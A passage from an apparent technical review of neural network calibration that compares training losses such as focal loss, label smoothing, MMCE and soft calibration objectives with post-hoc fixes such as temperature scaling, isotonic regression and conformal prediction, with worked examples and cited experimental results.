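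Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these cases. The curve with the lowest expected log loss rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to about 0.81 at x = 1, so every output between 0.5 and 0.8 comes from the region where the true probability is 0.5. More data wouldn't help. Logistic regression could have output 0.5 for every case and been perfectly calibrated, but its loss would have been higher.

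Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when adjusting its outputs cannot lower its expected loss. If the event happens in only 50% of the cases where a model outputs 0.7, changing those outputs to 0.5 lowers the loss. If it happens in 70% of them, no change lowers the loss, because the loss is proper. In the counterexample, changing every output between 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.5 would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce a curve with that shape.

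They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models that covers only gradual adjustments, which change similar outputs by similar amounts. If the best such adjustment lowers the expected squared loss by g, a smoothed measure of calibration error lies between g/2 and √g. For example, if no gradual adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can make such an adjustment in its own last layers. If training has left no easy way to reduce expected loss, we should therefore expect the network to be calibrated. It still might not output the true p(y|x), since a model that predicts the base rate for everyone is also calibrated.

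The theorem is about expected loss, though, and training minimizes the training loss. In the earlier table, shrinking the logits from 4 to 2.2 would lower the test loss by 0.093 but raise the training loss from 0.018 to 0.105, so minimizing the training loss does not lead to this change. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why older and newer networks differ in calibration. Older image classifiers fitted every label in small datasets, while many newer models learn from so much data that their training and test losses are almost the same. Language models that see most of their text only once are the clearest case, although the later training that turns them into assistants can undo their calibration.

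This account is plausible but unproven. If it is right, more data can improve calibration without a new loss function, which weakens the argument that we need a better objective because standard training often fails.

### Margins and curvature during training

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, measured calibration throughout training instead of only at the end. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, using five different training algorithms. Alongside ECE they tracked sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves when the parameters move in the most sensitive direction. On the training data, the two tended to rise and fall together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92 depending on the algorithm.

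Morosini and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the other labels. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. For K labels, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × E[exp(−margin)]

and that a similar bound holds for sharpness. (They use the smallest margin within a short distance of each input, which can only make the bound looser.) A few confident mistakes can account for most of the right-hand side, since a margin of −4 contributes 55 to the average and a margin of 4 contributes only 0.018.

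The bound is informative for training data but much less so for test data. In the earlier example, doubling the logits from 2 to 4 on a training set with no errors lowers the bound from 0.135 to 0.018. On the test set, the same doubling raises the bound from 0.86 to 5.5, which is uninformative because ECE cannot exceed 1. The actual ECE rises only from 0.02 to 0.08.

In the experiments, ECE and sharpness on test images had a correlation of at least 0.96 for three of the algorithms, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. Muon produced unusually large margins on the training images, so its training ECE fell almost to zero, yet it was severely overconfident on the test images. Low sharpness didn't guarantee good calibration. An algorithm designed to find flat regions of the loss kept sharpness low, but its training ECE peaked about as high as in ordinary training.

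Morosini and colleagues conclude that engineers should control margins directly. They propose a loss that does this and report that it improves calibration on new data without reducing accuracy. Their evidence comes from small vision tasks, so the results may not hold for large networks.

### Newer networks can be underconfident

Later work doesn't support the claim that all modern networks are overconfident, for which people often cite the 2017 results. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration still got worse under distribution shift. In some newer model families, however, it got worse so slowly that the accompanying loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

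Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence rather than overconfidence in three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). These models were more accurate than three established ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but their underconfidence gave them higher ECE. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 9.4 percentage points below its accuracy, or about 77%.

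Underconfidence also changes how distribution shift affects calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established ones. Hekler and colleagues point out that a shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which makes an overconfident model's calibration worse but moves an underconfident model towards calibration. The newer models' ECE therefore fell even though they had not become better at judging their own accuracy.

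The pattern on ImageNet didn't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated on all four datasets than the two transformers, Vision Transformer and BEiT. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every model, including the newer ones. A hospital therefore can't infer how well calibrated a model will be on its own patients from results on ordinary photographs.

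Nobody has yet shown why the newer models are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues suggest the design of the networks, the data used for their initial training, and techniques that discourage overfitting as possible causes. The initial training data can't be the whole explanation, because the Vision Transformer also started from a large version of ImageNet. Techniques against overfitting are a plausible cause, since anything that keeps logits small can make them too small. In the earlier table, logits of size 1 give a confidence of 0.73 at 90% accuracy, and a test loss almost as high as that of logits of size 4. A new loss that only penalized high confidence would make a model like ConvNeXt worse.

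### The loss makes no demand on p(x)

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a second gap would remain. Over all inputs, the expected loss is

Σ p(x) × (expected cross-entropy at x)

where p(x) is only a weight, which is zero for an input that never occurs. Suppose two networks give the same outputs for every chest X-ray. Shown a photograph of a cat, one gives pneumonia a probability of 0.99 and the other gives each of its three labels a probability of one third. Their expected losses on chest X-rays are identical, so cross-entropy gives no reason to prefer the second network.

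A network's response to such inputs depends on how it is built. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, analysed networks whose units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the differences between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier.

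Suppose the difference between two labels' logits in this last region is 0.5a − 1, where a is the multiplier. At a = 2, each label gets a probability of 0.5. At a = 10, the difference is 4 and the confidence is 0.98, and at a = 100 the confidence is practically 1. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction as a grows, provided that no two labels' logits depend on the input in exactly the same way within any region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this, because the differences still grow with a.

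Radial basis function networks don't behave like this. Each logit is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input gets further from the training examples. Far from the data, all the logits are therefore close to zero, so each of the K labels gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of finding ordinary neural networks with the same guarantee.

Their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. It does show that cross-entropy doesn't make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and that rescaling the network's outputs can't fix this in general. Hein and colleagues added a second term to the loss that penalizes confidence on images of random noise and on the nearby images where the network is most confident. They report that this greatly reduced confidence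 on noise and also reduced it on unrelated sets of photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. The extra term trains the network to be uncertain about a kind of input the engineers chose in advance, which is less than learning p(x). Hein and colleagues also considered adding a model of the inputs, but thought it less promising because other researchers had recently found that such models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images.

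## The case for losses that get the class probabilities right

Supporters of new training losses argue that a network should learn calibration during training rather than have its outputs corrected afterwards. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, observe that engineers measure calibration error but don't train a network's weights to reduce it. Every weight can change during training, so a network could learn to be less confident about blurred X-rays and stay confident about clear ones. Temperature scaling can't do this when both kinds of X-ray produce the same logits, because it divides all logits by a single number, the temperature. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, object that methods that simply hold confidence down also lower it for many predictions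 that deserve high confidence. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, point out that correcting outputs after training can also make forecasts less sharp, moving them away from 0 and 1.

Training for calibration might also reduce the need for held-out data. Recalibration needs labelled cases that the network hasn't trained on, and a hospital with only 2,000 scans of a rare illness may not want to set 200 of them aside. Most of the new losses have settings that engineers usually choose by comparing networks on held-out cases, which makes the saving smaller. But once engineers have chosen the settings, they can retrain on all the cases.

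All these losses aim to represent the data distribution only in the narrow sense of getting the class probabilities p(y|x) right, so none of them models p(x). Some replace cross-entropy with another proper loss, some soften the targets or discourage certainty, and some add a penalty for miscalibration.

### Training on the Brier score

The Brier score, summed over all labels, can also serve as a training loss. Like cross-entropy, it is proper, but it has an upper limit. If a network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.01, its cross-entropy is 4.6 and its Brier score is 1.96. As that probability approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, while the Brier score approaches its maximum of 2.

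The benefit of larger logits also shrinks faster under the Brier score than under cross-entropy. As the probability of the correct label rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the rate at which raising that label's logit lowers the loss falls tenfold for cross-entropy and about ninetyfold for the Brier score. Brier training should therefore inflate the logits less, although the training loss is still lowest when every recorded label gets a probability of 1.

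### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the targets. For K labels and a smoothing factor α, the targets are

1 − α for the correct label, and α/(K − 1) for each of the others

With ten labels and α = 0.05, the target is 0.95 for the correct label and about 0.006 for each of the others. The loss on a training image is then lowest when the correct logit is about 5.1 above the rest, so the logits no longer grow without limit.

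Focal loss keeps the targets and changes the weight of each case. If q is the probability given to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q

Setting the exponent γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Setting it to 2 multiplies the loss by 0.01 for a case at q = 0.9 and by 0.81 for a case at q = 0.1. Researchers first used focal loss to find objects in photographs, where easy cases vastly outnumber hard ones.

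In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed focal loss as a remedy for miscalibration. They followed a network through training on CIFAR-10 and found that the late rise in test loss came entirely from images it misclassified with growing confidence. Focal loss slows this growth by giving confident training cases less influence. By their formula, with γ = 3, a case at q = 0.9 moves the last layer's weights about 260 times less than it would under cross-entropy, while a case with q below about 0.25 moves them more.

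### The focal loss experiments of 2020

Mukhoti and colleagues compared six losses on eleven combinations of dataset and network. The table shows the results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. In the last row, γ is 5 for cases with q below 0.2 and 3 for the rest.

| Training loss | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.5 | 3.4 | 23.3 |
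| Brier score | 6.5 | 3.6 | 23.4 |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE penalty | 15.3 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 23.4 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 22.8 |
| Focal loss, varying γ | 4.5 | 2.0 | 23.2 |

Focal loss with a varying exponent had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the eleven combinations, and in all eleven after temperature scaling. However, the differences on CIFAR-10 after scaling were at most 0.4 points. Brier training did nearly as well on some networks but sometimes reduced accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Brier training had an error of 53.2%, compared with 49.8% for cross-entropy.

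The exception was a text task with only two labels, positive and negative, where focal loss with γ = 3 raised ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best temperature was 0.5, which doubles every logit, so the network had become badly underconfident.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less certain about unfamiliar images. They measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image got a more uncertain output than a familiar one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, switching from cross-entropy to focal loss with a varying exponent raised this figure from 62% to 91% for a 110-layer ResNet, but only from 97% to 98% for a wider network. Most of the gain came from the 110-layer network, where cross-entropy had done unusually badly and Brier training reached 95%. The gains were steadier on noisy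 versions of familiar photographs, at six to eight points. These tests measure how well a network ranks images by uncertainty, so they don't establish that its probabilities are right on unfamiliar or noisy images.

### Penalties for miscalibration

Kumar and colleagues proposed adding a direct measure of miscalibration to cross-entropy. Their measure is the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). Let c be the confidence of a prediction, let a be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c′ and a′ be the same for a second prediction. In the form that appears in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019),

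MMCE² = E[(a − c)(a′ − c′) k(c, c′)]

The function k gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. The usual choice, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), is exp(−|c − c′|/0.4), which is 1 for equal confidences and 0.37 for confidences 0.4 apart.

Suppose a network makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9. If nine are right, the errors a − c add up to zero, and the penalty is zero. If only six are right, the average error is −0.3 and MMCE² is 0.09. Unlike ECE, MMCE needs no bins, and it changes smoothly with the network's outputs. Over a population, it is zero only when confidence is calibrated, a result that *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits to Kumar and colleagues. Engineers multiply the penalty by a weight and add it to cross-entropy, as in *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications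 using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024).

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, took a different route. They call a prediction uncertain if the entropy of the output is above a threshold, and sort a batch of predictions into four groups. A right prediction adds to the count n_AC if the network was certain and to n_AU if it wasn't, while a wrong one adds to n_IC or n_IU in the same way. Their loss, AvUC, is

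log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

The AvUC loss is zero when every right prediction is certain and every wrong one uncertain. Training uses smooth approximations of the counts of right and wrong, certain and uncertain predictions. AvUC was designed mainly for Bayesian networks, which treat their weights as uncertain, but it can also be added to an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the network's ECE from 4.6% to 3.4% on clean images and from 31.5% to 23.2% on the most heavily corrupted ones.

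Karandikar and colleagues, however, got poor calibration when they added AvUC to ordinary networks, and they attributed this to its smooth approximations. These weight each wrong but certain prediction by 1 − c, where c is the confidence, so the network can lower its loss by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Their replacement, soft AvUC, drops this factor and turns the threshold into a gradual transition.

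### One training step with soft bins

Karandikar and colleagues' other objective is a version of ECE that a network can train on. Ordinary ECE is unsuitable because its bins have hard edges. A small change in confidence either leaves a prediction in the same bin or moves it abruptly into the next, so bin membership provides no useful gradient. Their version uses soft bins, which overlap, so each prediction belongs partly to several.

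Suppose there are five bins, centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A training step begins in the usual way. The network classifies a batch of images, and the program records the confidence c of each prediction and whether it was right. The program then gives each prediction a share in every bin. If ξ_j is the centre of bin j, the share is

exp(−(c − ξ_j)²/T) / Σ exp(−(c − ξ_m)²/T)

where the sum runs over all the bins and T controls how far they overlap. With T = 0.01, a prediction with a confidence of 0.85 has a share of 88% in the bin at 0.9 and 12% in the bin at 0.7. At a confidence of 0.86, the shares would be 92% and 8%.

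The program next calculates the accuracy of each bin, weighting each prediction by its share in that bin. The penalty is the average gap between each prediction's confidence and the accuracy of the bins it belongs to. If every prediction in the batch has a confidence of 0.85 but only 60% are right, the penalty is 0.25, and lowering every confidence to 0.84 would reduce it to 0.24.

Finally, the program multiplies the penalty by a coefficient β, adds it to cross-entropy or focal loss, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the total. Cross-entropy alone would keep raising confidence in the 60% of predictions that are right, so the effect of the penalty depends on β.

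### The soft calibration experiments of 2021

Karandikar and colleagues tried these penalties on three sets of photographs. They reported the best-calibrated runs among those whose accuracy came within 1% of the best run without a penalty. They squared the gaps and used bins with equal numbers of cases, so the ECE figures in the table, given in per cent, aren't comparable with those of Mukhoti and colleagues.

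| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and temperature scaling | Cross-entropy with MMCE | Best soft objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.10 | 5.36 | 4.77 | 1.57 (soft AvUC with focal loss) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.19 (soft bins with focal loss) |
| ImageNet | 3.81 | 2.17 | 3.12 | 2.26 (soft AvUC with cross-entropy) |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is large, and accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.1%. On ImageNet, the largest of the three datasets, cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling did slightly better than any soft objective alone. Adding temperature scaling to the soft objectives lowered ECE on ImageNet to 1.92%.

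On corrupted versions of the CIFAR photographs, training for calibration gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy with temperature scaling. Focal loss and MMCE gave the best results, although the soft objectives had given better calibration on clean images. Karandikar and colleagues did not recommend any one method for shifted data. Focal loss had left their CIFAR-100 network underconfident, which may explain part of its advantage, just as underconfidence happened to help ConvNeXt on newer photographs.

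Soft AvUC had the lowest ECE on three shifted versions of ImageNet, but the differences between losses were small compared with how much the shift worsened calibration. On one version, made up of paintings, cartoons and similar images, ECE was above 20% for every loss tested.

Researchers still measure new methods against these losses. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) uses focal loss, label smoothing, MMCE and soft AvUC as baselines.

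### Do these losses recover p(y|x)?

We can test whether these losses aim at the true label probabilities by finding which output has the lowest expected loss when those probabilities are known. Take an input with two possible labels, one of which has a probability of 0.9. For cross-entropy and the Brier score, the best output is 0.9. For label smoothing with α = 0.05, it is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. For focal loss with γ = 2, the expected loss is

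−0.9 (1 − q)² log q − 0.1 q² log(1 − q)

and the best output is about 0.69. The expected loss there is 0.088. At the true probability of 0.9 it is 0.187, which is worse than the 0.173 for an output of 0.5. Focal loss thus penalizes the truth more than a coin toss in this case, because it almost ignores the 90% of cases that a confident output gets right and keeps most of the loss on the other 10%.

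*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two labels, the output that minimizes the expected loss is underconfident unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The order of the labels stays correct, so accuracy need not suffer, but decisions based on a probability threshold can be badly wrong. With γ = 2, an output of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.3%. A hospital that treated everyone with an output above 10% would treat many patients whose risk was far too low to justify it.

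The distortion is reversible in theory. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the best outputs:

p_k = h(q_k) / Σ h(q_j), where h(q) = q / ((1 − q)^γ − γ (1 − q)^(γ−1) q log q)

For γ = 2, the formula turns 0.694 back into 0.90. In a simulation with three labels and known probabilities, it removed almost all the error, while temperature scaling left a large error. On real photographs, the formula improved calibration for house numbers but worsened it for ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10.

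The formula fails when a network overfits its training labels, because its outputs then no longer minimize the expected loss. Focal loss therefore gives p(y|x) only if training minimizes the expected loss, and in that case cross-entropy would have given it without conversion.

The penalties differ in this respect, because the true label probabilities both minimize expected cross-entropy and make MMCE zero. Adding MMCE to cross-entropy therefore does not change the target, and adding a soft-binned penalty barely changes it if the bins are narrow. But neither penalty can make a model learn the label distribution by itself. Both are zero or nearly zero for a model that always outputs the base rate, and both use only the highest predicted probability. The skin-lesion model that always ruled out cancer would incur no MMCE penalty, and only cross-entropy would penalize it.

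Calibration penalties can also have little to correct on the training data, because a network that gets every training label right with a confidence near 1 is well calibrated on those cases. This may be why MMCE helped so little before temperature scaling in the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues. Karandikar and colleagues devised a training procedure to address this problem.

AvUC rewards separating right predictions from wrong ones, which is useful for deciding which cases to pass to a doctor, but it doesn't lead to the true probabilities. Suppose a network is right in 60% of a group of identical cases. Using the plain counts, the AvUC loss is 0.51 if the network is certain about all of them and 0.92 if it is uncertain about all of them, so certainty gives the lower loss even though the right confidence is only 0.6.

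### Why focal loss can still help

Komisarenko and Kull (2024) offer an explanation for why focal loss gives good results even if it has the wrong target. In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, they prove that focal loss is the same as a proper loss applied to a sharpened version of the network's outputs. Training fits the sharpened outputs to the labels, but the deployed network gives the unsharpened outputs, which are less confident.

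With two labels, the sharpening is almost exactly temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. They show that it multiplies the logits by a factor between γ + 1 − log(γ + 1)/2 and γ + 1, which for γ = 2 means between 2.45 and 3. In the earlier example, sharpening 0.694 to 0.90 raises the logit from 0.82 to 2.20, a factor of 2.7, which is within this range.

Now suppose training has pushed the sharpened confidence up to 0.997 on predictions that are right only 90% of the time. Without the sharpening, the network's confidence is 0.96 if γ is 1, 0.90 if γ is 2, and 0.84 if γ is 3. Only γ = 2 is calibrated, because the underconfidence from focal loss happens to cancel the overconfidence from overfitting. Komisarenko and Kull make a similar calculation for real networks. Those trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, while focal loss at its usual settings has a built-in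 temperature of about 0.4 to 0.5, so the product is close to 1. This explanation is rough, because it assumes that both losses overfit to the same degree.

Experiments support the view that focal loss offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Komisarenko and Kull found that the temperature giving the lowest log loss fell from 1.31 with cross-entropy to 1.05, 0.87 and 0.70 as focal loss's exponent γ rose to 1, 3 and 7. The two higher exponents overcorrected, leaving the networks underconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best exponent for CIFAR-10 was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and that it rose to 3 when the largest network had only a tenth of the data. Bigger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overfitting, so they need a larger correction. On most of 30 other datasets, focal loss did worse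 than cross-entropy.

Komisarenko and Kull's statement that the sharpening always raises the highest probability does not always hold when there are many labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues had shown that focal loss can also produce overconfidence. By their formula, with 1,000 labels and γ = 1, if the model gives the top label 0.05 and splits the rest equally among the others, the top label's true probability is only 0.046. The effect is small and occurs when predictions are very uncertain.

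Focal loss may have benefits beyond lowering confidence. If it didn't, networks trained with focal loss and with cross-entropy would be equally good after temperature scaling. Komisarenko and Kull measured log loss after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.81 with focal loss (γ = 3) and 0.88 with cross-entropy, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was 2.01 with focal loss (γ = 7) and 2.21 with cross-entropy. Because log loss is proper, the focal-loss networks gave better probabilities on average on these two datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, log loss was 0.19 with focal loss (γ = 3) and 0.16 with cross-entropy. These results are the best evidence that an improper loss can bring a network closer to p(y|x), but the benefit depends on the dataset.

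Not every network needs its confidence lowered. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants of focal loss, including one that reverses its effect. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes AdaFocal, which changes the exponent in focal loss during training depending on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on a validation set. Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's published results. The method also needs held-out data throughout training, so it loses one of the advantages that supporters claimed for calibrating a network as it learns.

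## The case for recalibrating after training, and how the two compare

Some researchers accept that standard training often leaves networks miscalibrated, but don't see this as a reason to change the training. Refinement error is much harder to lower than calibration error. To lower refinement error, a network that reads X-rays has to find features that separate ill patients from healthy ones, which takes all its weights and as much data as possible. A simple formula fitted to some held-out cases can remove much of the calibration error. These researchers therefore argue that engineers should train for refinement and correct the probabilities afterwards.

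In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and recalibrating afterwards. This could benefit networks like the 2017 ResNet, which would have been less accurate if training had stopped at its lowest test loss.

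Recalibration is also often the only option. A hospital that buys a network usually can't retrain it, but it can correct the outputs using data from its own patients, and do so again when a new scanner arrives or an illness becomes more common.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

Temperature scaling uses a single number, the temperature T. An engineer freezes the trained network, runs it on held-out cases with known labels and records the logits. She then chooses the T that minimizes log loss on those cases when every logit is divided by T. The software divides the logits of each new case by the same T before the softmax. This doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

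Finding T is easy. Write β for 1/T, z_y for the logit of the correct label and q_k for the probabilities at the current β. The slope of the average loss as β grows is

average over cases of (Σ q_k z_k − z_y)

This slope never falls as β grows, so a program can find the point where it is zero by repeatedly halving an interval.

One model in the earlier table is right 90% of the time. It always gives one label a logit of 4 and the other a logit of 0, so its confidence is 0.98. At β = 1 the slope is 4 × 0.982 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.33, which means β is too large. At β = 0.5 the slope is −0.08, so β is too small. The slope reaches zero at β = 0.549, or T = 1.82. Dividing the logit of 4 by 1.82 gives 2.2 and a confidence of 0.90, which matches the accuracy, and the test loss falls from 0.418 to 0.325.

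Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed this correction for deep networks in 2017. It has only one parameter, and with 5,000 held-out images it cut the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. This result is the main reason people doubt that calibration requires a new training loss.

Recalibration still needs enough held-out data to estimate the temperature precisely. Suppose a hospital sets aside 200 scans and the model's true accuracy is 90%. Sampling error alone can easily produce a measured accuracy anywhere from 86% to 94%, which in the example gives a fitted temperature anywhere from 2.2 down to 1.45. With 2,000 scans, the temperature range narrows to between about 1.94 and 1.70. Even the worst temperature in the 200-scan range leaves confidence within about four points of accuracy, compared with eight points before the correction.

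A bigger weakness is that a single temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, 60 were overconfident (0.95 confidence against 0.85 accuracy) and 40 were underconfident (0.60 against 0.65). If there are only two labels, the first group needs a temperature of 1.7 and the second needs 0.66. The temperature with the lowest log loss across all 100 predictions is about 1.64, which changes the confidences to 0.86 and 0.56. ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04, but the second group becomes more underconfident.

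### Corrections with more freedom

Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full table of weights. If z is the list of K logits, the corrected probabilities are

softmax(Wz + b)

where W has K rows and K columns and b adds a constant to each label's score. The correction can learn, for example, that a high logit for pneumonia should also raise the probability of tuberculosis. It can even change the top label. But it has K(K + 1) parameters, which is 12 for three labels, 10,100 for a hundred and about a million for a thousand. In the 2017 experiments, fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling is a compromise that gives each label only its own multiplier and its own constant.

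Isotonic regression assumes no formula. For a yes-or-no event, it finds the step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out outcomes, requiring only that a higher output never gets a lower corrected probability. With enough data, it would correct both groups in the example, changing 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.60 to 0.65.

When the observed frequencies are out of order, isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups. Suppose four equally large groups have outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens in 10%, 40%, 30% and 70% of them. The method gives the middle two groups their average, 35%. If the reversal was sampling noise, merging removes a real difference between safer and riskier cases, and refinement gets worse. Centred isotonic regression avoids this by drawing straight lines between the centres of the merged blocks, so higher outputs nearly always get higher probabilities.

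### CalArena's comparison of corrections

Papers on these methods often reach opposite conclusions, partly because they use only a few datasets and judge by ECE. For CalArena, Berta and colleagues collected the predictions of existing models in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset. They fitted dozens of corrections on the validation predictions and evaluated them on the test predictions.

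Berta and colleagues mainly measured how much the Brier score falls after correction. A correction can't lower refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration. A correction that blurs useful distinctions raises refinement error, which counts against it. To combine the experiments, they calculated each method's win rate, the average share of competitors it beats, including the option of leaving the model alone.

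| Predictions | Experiments | Best win rate | Win rate with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, tabular data, older models | 832 | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Two labels, tabular data, newer models | 314 | over 0.7 | under 0.5 |
| Two labels, images | 13 | over 0.8 | under 0.2 |
| Several labels, tabular data, older models | 520 | nearly 0.7 | under 0.5 |
| Several labels, images | 20 | nearly 0.95 | under 0.2 |

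Recalibration therefore helped far more reliably for image networks than for models of tabular data. For older models of tabular data with two labels, no correction consistently beat doing nothing.

With two labels, the best methods overall were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration. All three apply a simple formula to the logit or to log probabilities. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and quadratic scaling adds a term for the square of the logit. Applying Platt's formula to the probabilities instead of the logits, as the popular scikit-learn software does, made the older tabular models worse.

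With several labels, structured matrix scaling worked best. It has the same parameters as matrix scaling but penalizes large ones, with penalties that depend on the number of labels and held-out cases. Without suitable penalties, matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. Fitting a full matrix was too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The best method there mixed the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all labels, and ordinary temperature scaling came third.

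Methods that sort outputs into bins ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. The many papers that judge corrections by ECE alone may therefore have reached unreliable conclusions about them.

Quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling come from an earlier paper by the four researchers who built CalArena. They have published the data and code, and other people's methods, such as Platt scaling and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve, also did well, so the overall findings don't depend on the researchers' own methods. A more serious limit for deep learning is that only 41 of the experiments involve images. CalArena also compares corrections only with one another, so it can't show whether correcting a network is better than training it differently.

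### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data. It gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, even if the network's own probabilities are poor.

Suppose a hospital wants sets of diagnoses that include the right one at least 90% of the time, and has 99 held-out patients. For each patient, it calculates a score, which is one minus the probability the network gave the true diagnosis. It then takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the network outputs 0.70 for healthy, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.10 for tuberculosis, the set is healthy and pneumonia.

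The guarantee requires the 99 old patients and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. For n held-out cases and a permitted error rate of α, the hospital would use the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

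The guarantee holds however good or bad the network is, though a bad network produces large sets. But the 90% is an average over all patients, so the guarantee would still hold if the sets were right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total and for only 70% of the remaining fifth. The guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift, for example when patients come from a new scanner, because they are not exchangeable with the earlier patients.

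For the treatment decisions in earlier sections, a set is also less useful than a probability. A hospital that treats everyone whose risk of pneumonia is above 10% can't tell from the set "healthy or pneumonia" whether a patient's risk is 3% or 60%. Venn-Abers calibration, a related method for yes-or-no events, produces probabilities. It adds the new patient to the held-out data, first as healthy and then as ill, and fits isotonic regression each time. If the two fits give 8% and 12%, the gap shows how much the answer depends on a single case. In CalArena, merging the two numbers into one probability worked well for images with two labels but barely helped on tabular data.

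### After correction, the choice of loss matters much less

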